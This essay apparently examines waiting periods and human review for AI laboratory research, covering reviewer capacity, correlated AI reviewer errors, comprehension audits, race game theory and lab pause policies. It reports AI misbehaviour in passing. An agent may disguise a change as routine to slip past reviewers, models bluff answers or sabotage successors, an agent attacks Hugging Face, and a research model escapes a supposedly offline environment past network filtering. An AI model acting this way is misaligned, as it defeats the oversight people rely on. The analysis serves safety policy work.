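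Reviewers' skills may also decline. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a programming library with AI help became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. If lack of practice meant reviewers needed three hours per result instead of two, the original ten would review about 13 results a day instead of 20.

The reviewers could instead choose 20 results at random and review each one fully. Ghanem predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample catches more flaws than approving every item, because people who approve all day stop checking. He presents this as an untested hypothesis. If a full review catches 90% of flaws, fully reviewing a fifth of the results catches 18% of all flaws, so sampling would do better only if rushed reviews of everything caught less than 18%. Rastogi's participants caught 48% of the planted errors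 in ten seconds, although those errors were far simpler than a subtle flaw in a training method.

The argument for sampling is stronger if the laboratory acts on the whole batch, as factories do when they send back a shipment because a few parts fail inspection. Suppose that the laboratory returns all 100 results for rechecking if at least two of the 20 in the sample are flawed, and that a full review finds every flaw. The laboratory would then return the batch about 95% of the time if 20 of the results are flawed, and about 26% of the time if five are.

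A waiting period makes it possible to review only a sample, because the 80 results that nobody read are still unused when the review ends. Without a hold, other agents might already have built on them. However, the laboratory can no longer claim that a person considered each result, and a single dangerous finding in an otherwise good batch will usually get through.

Reviewers could also focus on the work where a mistake would matter most. Ghanem bases a machine's freedom to act on how bad a wrong action would be, how easily people could undo it, whether there is time to review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary could shape the inputs. A mistaken change to a plotting script would do little harm and be easy to reverse, so an agent could make such changes alone. Under his rules, people must always decide whether to retrain or replace a model that builds, defends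 or tests software. If the same rule applied to research, people would have to decide whether a finding enters the training recipe.

If five of the day's 100 results are proposals to change the recipe, the reviewers could spend six hours on each and have ten left for a random sample of the other 95. This is probably the best use of 40 hours, but it depends on ranking the results correctly. The finding about the order of arithmetic problems looked minor when it concerned one small model. After thirty other experiments had relied on it, an error in it would have been much more serious, even though the record hadn't changed. A laboratory would therefore need to re-rank a result whenever other work starts to depend on it.

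The ranking is also an obvious target for manipulation. An agent trying to get a change past the reviewers would describe it as routine, so the random sample has to include results ranked at the bottom.

### AI summaries and AI reviewers

If an AI summary cut the time for a proper review from two hours to 24 minutes, ten people could handle all 100 results. But the summary could bias the reviewer toward its conclusions, and it may omit evidence she needs. In the arithmetic example, if the agent hadn't noticed that test problems had leaked into the training data, the summary wouldn't mention it.

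An AI reviewer can read everything, but it may miss the same flaws that the AI researcher makes. Ghanem expresses the risk in a formula that goes back to research on software in the 1980s. In simplified form,

chance of an undetected flaw = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the researcher tends to make mistakes on the same work where the reviewer tends to miss them. Suppose half of all findings are easy and half are hard. On easy ones, the researcher errs 2% of the time and the reviewer misses 5% of errors. On hard ones, the figures are 18% and 35%. The average flaw rate is 10% and the average miss rate is 20%, so if the two were independent, 2% of findings would pass review with a flaw. The true figure is 3.2%, because the errors and the misses both fall mostly on the hard findings.

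Ghanem argues that the problem is worse when the researcher and reviewer models come from the same family, because they share assumptions about what looks normal. He proposes measuring this by comparing how often the reviewer misses the researcher's own flaws with how often it misses independently planted flaws. In the example, the reviewer misses 32% of the researcher's flaws and 20% overall, a ratio of 1.6. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence.

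Other studies that Ghanem cites support part of this. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running 23 models, write 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed in the same places, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous, but taking a majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues combined five models and got less than half the improvement they would have seen if the models had failed independently. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so the problem may grow. Nobody has tested whether models that build, defend and test the same software all fail together, as Ghanem suspects.

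Ordinary programs are often a better check than a second model. A script that searches the training data for copies of the test problems doesn't depend on an agent's assumptions, runs in seconds and checks every result equally thoroughly. It would have caught the leak but not the bluffing, which nobody had thought to look for. A laboratory can reasonably leave routine checks to programs and let AI reviewers send suspicious results to people. If the AI reviewers can also approve results, the wait no longer gives a person time to decide, however good those reviewers are.

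### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit to check whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Auditors choose a contribution, such as a set of experiments or a change to the training recipe, and question the people who directed the work and accepted its results, much as in a doctoral oral exam. If nobody can explain the contribution, the laboratory has to stop using it until someone can.

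The auditors need to be experts, ideally outsiders with long-term access to the laboratory. They spend about two weeks learning its methods and then follow its experiments, code changes and upcoming releases. They select some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while its reviewers leave far fewer comments. They prepare their questions without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to study for it.

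The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes. The contributors may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. Between them, they must show that they thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process they followed, and that they know the findings and the analysis well. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. The auditors give weight to what people understood when they approved the work, not what they learned for the audit.

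A contribution can pass, pass on condition that the team fills a minor gap by a deadline, or fail. If it fails, the laboratory must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. If a team doesn't hold the meeting in time, it faces the same restrictions as a team that failed, until the meeting takes place. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals aren't supposed to suffer for a bad result, because people who fear punishment hide what they don't know.

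In a fictional case from the paper, a five-person team has built a program that runs many experiments, ranks the resulting models and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and a person reviewed every change. The team leader describes the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens if an experiment stops early, he wrongly answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. The program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so a model could rank first because of scores on tests that were never run. Nobody in the room knows if that has ever happened, and the team fails the audit.

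In a second fictional case, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, runs the test again and reports only the second score. He can't justify leaving out the first score, but he can describe what he did, what might have caused the strange result and what he doesn't know. His team passes the audit, with a recommendation to be more rigorous. Because an audit tests understanding, a team can pass with a false finding, so findings still need their own review.

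The main advantage of random audits is that the number a laboratory needs barely depends on how much research it produces. If a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits a laboratory needs for different levels of confidence.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
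|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits per quarter are enough to detect a 25% failure rate, whether the laboratory makes a thousand contributions or a hundred thousand. They are much less useful for finding rare problems. If 1% of contributions would fail, seventeen audits have only about a 16% chance of finding one.

The calculation also depends on failures being independent among the audited contributions. Suppose a laboratory has four teams of equal size, one of which understands none of its work. If auditors draw seventeen contributions at random from the whole laboratory, they will almost certainly include some of that team's. But auditors have to learn a team's systems before they can question it, so they may be tempted to spend the quarter with a single team. They would then have a 25% chance of choosing the team that doesn't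 understand its work, however many audits they did. Auditing some contributions from every team avoids this.

The numbers also depend on auditors recognising every failure. If they recognised only 60% of failures, the chance of detection with seventeen audits would still be about 94%, down from 99%.

No laboratory has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would occupy two full-time auditors for three months, taking about 1,000 auditor hours and 150 hours of the laboratory staff's time. Each audit would therefore take about 45 auditor hours, more than the ten reviewers together have in a day. That is a modest amount of time for evidence about a whole laboratory, but far too much to spend on every finding.

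A waiting period works well with audits because the laboratory can hold an audit before anything depends on the contribution, when a failure does less harm. The team can also legitimately use the wait to study what its agents did, because it will then understand the work before approving it.

### Limiting production

The remaining remedy is to limit how many results agents submit. A laboratory that can review 20 of the 100 results its agents produce each day could let them submit only 20. With a fourteen-day wait, it could get the same effect by holding at most 280 results at once and letting agents submit another only when one leaves. This is the only remedy here that guarantees every submitted result a full review without more reviewers, but the laboratory gives up 80 results a day.

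The loss from capping submissions may be smaller than it sounds, because a laboratory that can submit only 20 results will presumably choose the most promising. But a cap also encourages combining results. If agents put five findings into each submission, the count stays at 20 while reviewers have five times as much to read. A limit on reviewer hours would be harder to evade. Each submission would include an estimate of its review time, and the laboratory would accept no more than 40 hours of work a day.

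If people must understand research before approving it, they can approve only as much as they have time to understand. *AI Takeoff* (Bodkin, 2026) presents a model of AI research that includes such a requirement. In the model, agents run small experiments, the laboratory repeats the best one at a large scale, and some share of the gain turns out to have real value. Researchers divide their time between implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing agents, and requiring human accountability and understanding adds to their work.

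How much a laboratory loses depends on where its researchers find the time to study agents' work. If agents now write the code that a researcher used to spend three hours a day on, she can spend those hours studying their work and give up very little. If she has to take the time from judging experiments, the laboratory will choose its experiments less well or run fewer of them.

Bodkin expects AI to become good at predicting which small gains will survive at scale much sooner than at recognising which gains are worth having, because the first skill is easy to measure. If no requirement slows research, his model predicts AI that outperforms top experts in February 2029, or in June 2027 if both skills improve equally fast. These dates depend heavily on the assumptions, but the distinction between the two skills helps decide what reviewers should look at. A program can confirm that a training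 method raised a test score by four points. A reviewer with two hours would do better to use them checking whether the model has improved at arithmetic or is just more likely to bluff.

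## What waiting costs a laboratory in competition

The last premise of the argument for waiting periods is that the rule stays in force. A laboratory that holds its models and results for human review may have rivals that don't, and it will be tempted to drop the rule if the wait uses up too much of its lead. How much of the lead a given wait uses up depends on how fast the research is moving.

### The same wait on faster research

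Suppose each step of a research programme takes *s* days and needs the result of the step before. If every result must wait *D* days before anyone may use it, the programme takes (*s* + *D*)/*s* times as long as it would without the rule.

| Length of a step | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.5 times as long | 4 times |
| 15 days | 1.9 times | 7 times |
| 7 days | 3 times | 14 times |
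| 1 day | 15 times | 91 times |

If AI cut the length of a research step from 30 days to 1, a laboratory with no waiting period would become 30 times as fast. A laboratory with a 14-day wait would go from 44 days per step to 15, making it only about three times as fast. The same wait would therefore give a rival that ignores it a much larger advantage than before.

This arithmetic assumes that the laboratory has nothing else to do while a result is on hold. If it has fifteen unrelated projects made up of one-day steps, it can work on each in turn and finish a step every day, just as it would without the wait. But ten discoveries that each depend on the last would still take 150 days instead of ten, however many other projects were under way.

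The 2026 rules set a laboratory back less because they hold back new models rather than findings, and research continues with the previous model during the wait. If a new model makes research *k* times as fast, a wait of *D* days loses *D* × (1 − 1/*k*) days of work. With *k* at 1.5, a laboratory loses about 4.7 days per model from a fourteen-day wait and 20 days from a sixty-day wait.

Under Amodei's proposed law and Anthropic's own rule, a laboratory may also sell the new model during the wait. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes making this compulsory, with at least ninety days of public use before a model may help build its successor. He fears the leading laboratory will otherwise stop releasing its best models, because it stands to earn more by being first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than by selling what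 it has now, and because preparing a release slows its research.

Falling back on the previous model also helps less as research speeds up because, as Patel points out, the same gap in calendar time then represents a much larger gap in capability. If a laboratory finishes a model every sixty days, a ninety-day wait keeps its research one and a half generations behind. At one model every fifteen days, the same wait would keep it six generations behind. If each generation made research 1.5 times as fast, the laboratory would then work at less than a tenth of the speed its newest model would allow. In practice it would never reach one model every fifteen days, because the older models doing its research would take longer to produce new ones. The waiting period is meant to slow research in this way, but it would not slow a rival outside the rule.

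### Estimates of the total delay

Gould and Bostock estimated the effect of waiting periods with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which simulates how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and relied on its modelling, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. For comparison, the table also includes a limit on computing from Dean and Larsen.

| Restriction | What it delays | By how much | Estimate by |
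|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
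| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| Capability research limited to 15% of computing | The intelligence explosion | About a year | Dean and Larsen |

Lifland's estimates for waiting periods are medians with a wide spread. For the longer wait, he assumed the rule would start in January 2027.

Most of the differences come from the timing of the milestones. In these scenarios, full automation of AI research arrives first and superintelligence last, after more models have gone through the wait. The total delay can exceed a single wait because every new model has to wait, and a late model also delays its successors. In the example above, a sixty-day wait delays each of six models by 20 days, for a total of 120 days. That is close to Gould and Bostock's 126, but partly by luck, since the sum is much simpler than their simulation.

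The six-week delay of pretraining has little effect because it happens only once and researchers can use the time to find better methods for the postponed run. Lifland thinks his estimate of the effect is slightly too low, but even a one-week setback would be small compared with the six-week delay.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) argue that a cap on computing slows research immediately, whereas a rule that forces a company to use older models has more of its effect in the long run. Setting politics aside, they would adopt both.

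The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made a rougher calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a critical reply to Amodei. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic past the point at which it could still stop its AI. Six waits of fourteen days would gain 84 days. This is more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate because Häggström generously assumed that no progress happens while a model is on hold. If research continued with the previous model at two-thirds of the speed, the six waits would gain only 28 days.

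### When skipping the wait pays

A law would impose these delays on every laboratory. A laboratory that waits voluntarily has to guess what its rivals will do, and it can use game theory to work out its best response.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a race between two companies that can develop AI safely or unsafely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces the two-player game and gives its rules. In each round, a safe company advances one step and an unsafe one advances 1.5, and each chooses before learning the other's choice. Unsafe development gives a higher payoff in every round, but its risk accumulates and does harm later. The extra speed is about what a laboratory would gain by skipping a fourteen-day wait after each thirty-day step, so the game reasonably represents a race between two laboratories that can keep a waiting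 period or skip it.

The table gives laboratory A's average payoff over the whole race if each side sticks to one policy. A laboratory that skips its waits eventually loses everything with probability *p*.

| | Rival always waits | Rival always skips |
|---|---|---|
| A always waits | 59 | 5.4 |
| A always skips | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

If *p* is 30% and the rival waits, A gets 85 by skipping and 59 by waiting. If the rival skips, A gets 48 by skipping and 5.4 by waiting. A therefore does better by skipping whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both skip and get 48, when they could have had 59 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it holds for *p* between about 13% and 51.5%. Below 13%, both laboratories do better if both skip than if both wait.

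If *p* is 70%, skipping brings A only 36 when the rival waits, so A should wait if the rival waits. But if the rival skips, A does better by skipping too, which brings 20, while waiting brings 5.4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. The situation is stable if both laboratories wait or if both skip. Waiting is the best reply to either choice by the rival only when *p* exceeds 92.1%.

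Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks people too readily assume that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he imagines two countries, one of them yours. The chance of human extinction is 10% if neither rushes to superintelligence, 50% if only yours does, and 60% if the other gets there first. You have a strong reason to rush if the other country is rushing. If it isn't, rushing adds forty percentage points to the risk of extinction, which is a very large risk to take in order to come first. He adds that a competitor who doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway, which is worse than either the prisoner's dilemma or the game he describes.

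In the two-company game, a laboratory that skips the wait risks only its own payoff, whereas the danger Carlsmith describes is shared. Shared danger makes waiting alone less attractive. If a disaster at its rival would also ruin A, its payoff of 5.4 for waiting alone would fall to 5.4 × (1 − *p*). Waiting would then never be the best reply to a rival that skips unless, as Carlsmith notes, a second reckless developer adds enough danger of its own.

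*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that competition strongly discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have more power than most to slow development. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge helps a lot in a stag hunt, where laboratories that would all rather wait may skip the waiting period because they doubt one another. It would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because each laboratory would skip the period even if it knew that the others were waiting.

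In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two firms that care only about profit could slow down without government help. In their model, the firms can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only stable outcome if that risk is low, pacing is the only one if it is high, and both are possible in between.

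When the risk jumps to a constant level λ as soon as capability passes safety, pacing together pays the firms at least as well as racing together if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible development, and *α* − *β* is the rate at which each firm's profit grows when both race. Suppose profits would grow at 40% a year and safety advances at half the fastest possible speed of development. Pacing is better once λ reaches 0.2 a year, which is about an 18% chance of disaster each year. Faster safety progress lowers this threshold because firms give up less profit by keeping to its pace. A laboratory that spends its waiting periods on safety research may therefore make later ones easier to keep.

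Even in the cooperative outcome, the firm that is behind always races. Only the leader stops, and it does so some way past what is known to be safe, then waits until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. A waiting period of equal length for everyone is a greater burden on the laboratories that are behind, which have the least reason to observe it.

### More competitors and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* rival teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*,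 where *e* is the enmity between them.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, a team that gives up a little safety gains a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly higher chance of disaster if it wins. The two balance at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The model also has versions in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. The percentages below follow from the paper's formulas.

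| Teams | Enmity *e* | Importance of skill *μ* | Disaster if nobody knows | If each knows its own | If all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A waiting period is one of the precautions counted in *s*. As research speeds up, the same wait lowers a laboratory's score more, much as if *μ*, the weight of skill relative to haste, had fallen. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in all three versions of the model. Halving the enmity lowers it, so laboratories can be much more careful if they regard a rival's success as nearly as good as their own.

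Surprisingly, information makes the competition less safe. When teams know where they stand, the winner cuts safety if it has a close rival or knows that it is weak and needs the advantage. Armstrong and colleagues call this effect an information hazard.

### What verification changes

Fudenberg and Koh reach almost the opposite conclusion. Pacing is harder to sustain when a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden for some time after it develops them, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

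The difference comes largely from what teams can do with the information. In the 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use what they know about their rivals only to decide how much safety to cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can slow down on the understanding that its rival will too, and speed up again if the rival doesn't. An auditor might provide most of the benefit with less of the hazard by confirming to rivals that a model stayed on hold, without revealing how good the model is.

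Verification can also make skipping the waiting period less profitable. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), an unsafe team may be found out, in which case customers reject its products and it earns nothing. If *p* is 30% in the two-company game and auditors have probability *q* of catching a laboratory that skips, its payoff against a rival that waits is 85 × (1 − *q*). Waiting is better once *q* exceeds about 31%, so detection need not be perfect to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. However, *q* would have to reach about 89% to make waiting the best reply even to a rival that skips.

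In a stag hunt, verification can help even without a penalty. If *p* is 70%, laboratory A does better by waiting if it thinks the rival is at least 40% likely to wait. An auditor's report could raise A's confidence above that level. Dean and Larsen expect their system of verified computing records to work partly this way, because competitors could trust a company that said it was slowing down.

They suggest that a company might publish its records every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps thirty projects chosen at random from those it doesn't count as capability research. If the company skipped a fourteen-day wait, its rivals might not find out until the wait would have been ending anyway. The rivals could then respond before the next model, but it would be too late to keep the first one out of use.

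Even perfect verification would address only some of the reasons laboratories race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three causes of racing: a laboratory discounts the future, part of the danger it creates falls on others, and it wants to win the prize before anyone else. Mutual trust mostly helps with the third. Two laboratories that could check each other completely might still agree on a shorter wait than the public would choose, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

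### Fixing mistakes later

Some software engineers would say that these delays are worth avoiding. When agents produce changes faster than people can read them, it often takes less time to let a change through and correct it later. If 5% of changes contain a fault that takes an hour to repair, repairs take an average of three minutes per change, which is too little to justify holding each one for two weeks.

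If speed is all that matters, the case against waiting is strong even for a training recipe. Suppose the recipe has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would force the laboratory to repeat a six-week training run, and reviewers would catch 60% of such flaws. A fourteen-day wait before the run would then save an average of 1.3 days of repeated training. Unless the hardware would be busy during the wait anyway, waiting would save time overall only if the chance of a flaw were above about 56%.

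But fixing a mistake later only works if someone notices it and can still undo it. A laboratory can retrain a model that makes up answers to arithmetic problems, but it can't retrieve stolen weights, and a model that has sabotaged its successor may leave nothing obvious to correct. Waiting makes most sense for errors that are hard to detect or undo, and an average repair time means little for them.

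Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a laboratory may still lose little time overall by going more slowly. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a fourteen-day wait sets a laboratory back 4.7 days per model, preventing one sixty-day setback in every dozen models would make up for the lost time. Parrack doesn't establish that a steadier pace would have prevented OpenAI's setbacks, and some of them happened during training or testing, before a wait on finished models would begin. Still, the wait would need to prevent so few setbacks that a laboratory worried about speed shouldn't dismiss the idea.

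### Whether progress catches up

Another objection is that waiting only postpones progress, which then arrives all at once when the restriction ends. Researchers often call this an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written when GPT-4 was the usual point of comparison, describes two possibilities for a laboratory that stops making larger training runs and later resumes. It may quickly reach the level it would have reached without the pause, or it may continue at its old rate and remain permanently behind by the length of the pause.

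If progress catches up fully after a pause, the laboratory loses no lasting part of its lead. If progress merely resumes, the laboratory loses ground, but there is no sudden jump. The truth is probably somewhere between, but these possibilities make it hard to defend two common complaints at once, that waiting is commercially ruinous and that it is pointless.

AI Impacts lists several reasons to doubt that a laboratory would fully recover. Laboratories learn from each training run how to do the next, and better models speed up research, bring in revenue and attract investment and staff. A laboratory that goes without these benefits for a while can't make up for them just by buying more hardware. If only the use of models is restricted, the laboratory has more room to catch up because it can still learn from training the models it holds.

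A waiting period on models combines both effects. If a legislature repealed a ninety-day wait, the models doing a laboratory's research would become ninety days more advanced overnight, but the laboratory would still lack the research that the held models would have done during the wait. With a fourteen-day wait, the jump would be only fourteen days. Because the jump grows with the length of the wait, there is reason to lift a long wait gradually, and short waits are relatively safe to try.

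Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later from a worse position. He distinguishes this from pacing, which means choosing a speed and changing it as circumstances require. A waiting period fits that description if somebody adjusts its length, but so would a company's practice of dropping the wait whenever a rival got close.

### The dispute over length

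Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. The waiting periods he proposed in November are short by that standard, and Gould and Bostock criticize him on this point, citing their estimate of four months. However, the wait was only one of the five measures he proposed.

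Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits would come later, and he believes safe development is possible. He counts on a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice and market pressure leads others to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. If he is right, a fourteen-day wait could change what rivals do, and therefore A's best reply.

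He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that this is a bad trade if the top isn't safe enough. A waiting period is also harder to copy than most good practices. A company may lose very little by publishing a safety technique, but it loses some of its lead with each wait. In the running example, a laboratory four weeks ahead would use up its lead in six models.

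Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". He distinguishes it from dropping out of the race, where a developer slows down even though it will fall behind. Häggström thinks Anthropic should be willing to drop out. He compares its situation to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Amodei's plan, in this comparison, amounts to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to about 85. He especially faults Amodei for recommending a wait of sixty to ninety days while making Anthropic wait only fourteen unless its competitors do the same. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it.

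The payoff table can't be used to answer Häggström, because he rejects the idea that a laboratory may weigh its share of a catastrophe against its position in the race. His opponents can reply that if the other laboratories continue, the world gains little time and the most cautious developer loses its influence. Which of them is right depends partly on how many rivals would follow that developer's example, but the table takes their behaviour as given. The two sides are closer on whether fourteen days is enough, since Amodei himself calls it a small first step.

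Lifland thinks even a long domestic wait would be too short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he thinks the US should go as slowly as it could without losing. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, similarly wrote when he signed the July statement that pacing works only if countries do it together. He added that a bad version could make things worse.

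A domestic rule might slow China somewhat even without an agreement. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and may steal American methods, so weaker American models would leave them less to learn from or steal. Parrack adds that the US has about nine times as much AI computing as China. By his estimate, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore wait for some time and still keep up. Keeping up depends on export controls and better security, since a rival that steals a model held for review can use it from the first day of the wait.

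## Which waiting periods have lasted

If competition erodes waiting periods, those that bind only one company should shrink or disappear first. AI laboratories offer little evidence on this, since hardly any had a fixed wait before 2026. Virologists, merging companies, stock exchanges and software security researchers have dealt with deliberate delays for much longer.

### OpenAI's testing time

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported testers' concerns that the company was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed the report that evaluators now had days to test a new model, sometimes less than a week. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates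 AI development*, the model was o3, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

The drop from six months to one week is about 96%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The six months apparently covered all the safety work between training GPT-4 and releasing it, while the shorter figure is the time particular testers had with a model. Automated tests also save some time. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

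No rule set a minimum, so OpenAI could shorten the tests without breaking a promise or asking anyone's permission. However, testing time didn't keep falling. METR had about three weeks to test GPT-5 that summer.

### Promises to pause

The large laboratories promised to pause under certain conditions rather than for a set number of days. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in October 2023, advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the matching safeguards weren't ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such conditions for halting development among the elements that companies' policies share.

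OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability cannot be released until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Only a model with "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI therefore decides for itself whether the condition for stopping has been met.

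The same revision added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company said it wouldn't do this lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". OpenAI also promised to announce any such change. In the payoff table for two laboratories, a company with this clause waits for as long as its rival does. That can be a sensible strategy, but one careless competitor can then lead every company with such a clause to loosen its rules.

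Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause on its own. The first version, in September 2023, had promised to pause training if the company's models became too capable for its safeguards. The third made any delay depend largely on whether Anthropic was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Amodei still wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he named no test for deciding that.

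These promises now have some legal force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European code of practice. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation, including breaking a promise to pause. But a company can withdraw that promise without penalty by rewriting its framework, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

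The companies' written promises grew weaker between April 2025 and February 2026, but their actual practices became stricter over the following months.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks and was already over when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced it on 18 August.

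The incident was one of two reasons. The other was that the company had determined on 7 August that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. Many of the jobs involving Astra stayed on hold until they met stricter security rules, which is roughly what the *Preparedness Framework* requires at that level. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run also stayed on hold, with no start date.

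The exemptions were broad. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to collect the evidence needed for the large run to proceed, and safety research had priority on the new, more secure systems. No rival joined the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of the model was straining the company's computing capacity.

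OpenAI had meanwhile adopted a rule that gives staff thirty minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert from its monitoring system is a false alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they must otherwise pause the run immediately. This is the right default, since a team that can't decide has to stop.

The stopping procedure failed about a month later. On 20 September, an internal research model working on a question in a supposedly offline environment found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within fifteen minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.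 If the thirty-minute rule applied to this alert, people took about five times as long as it allows.

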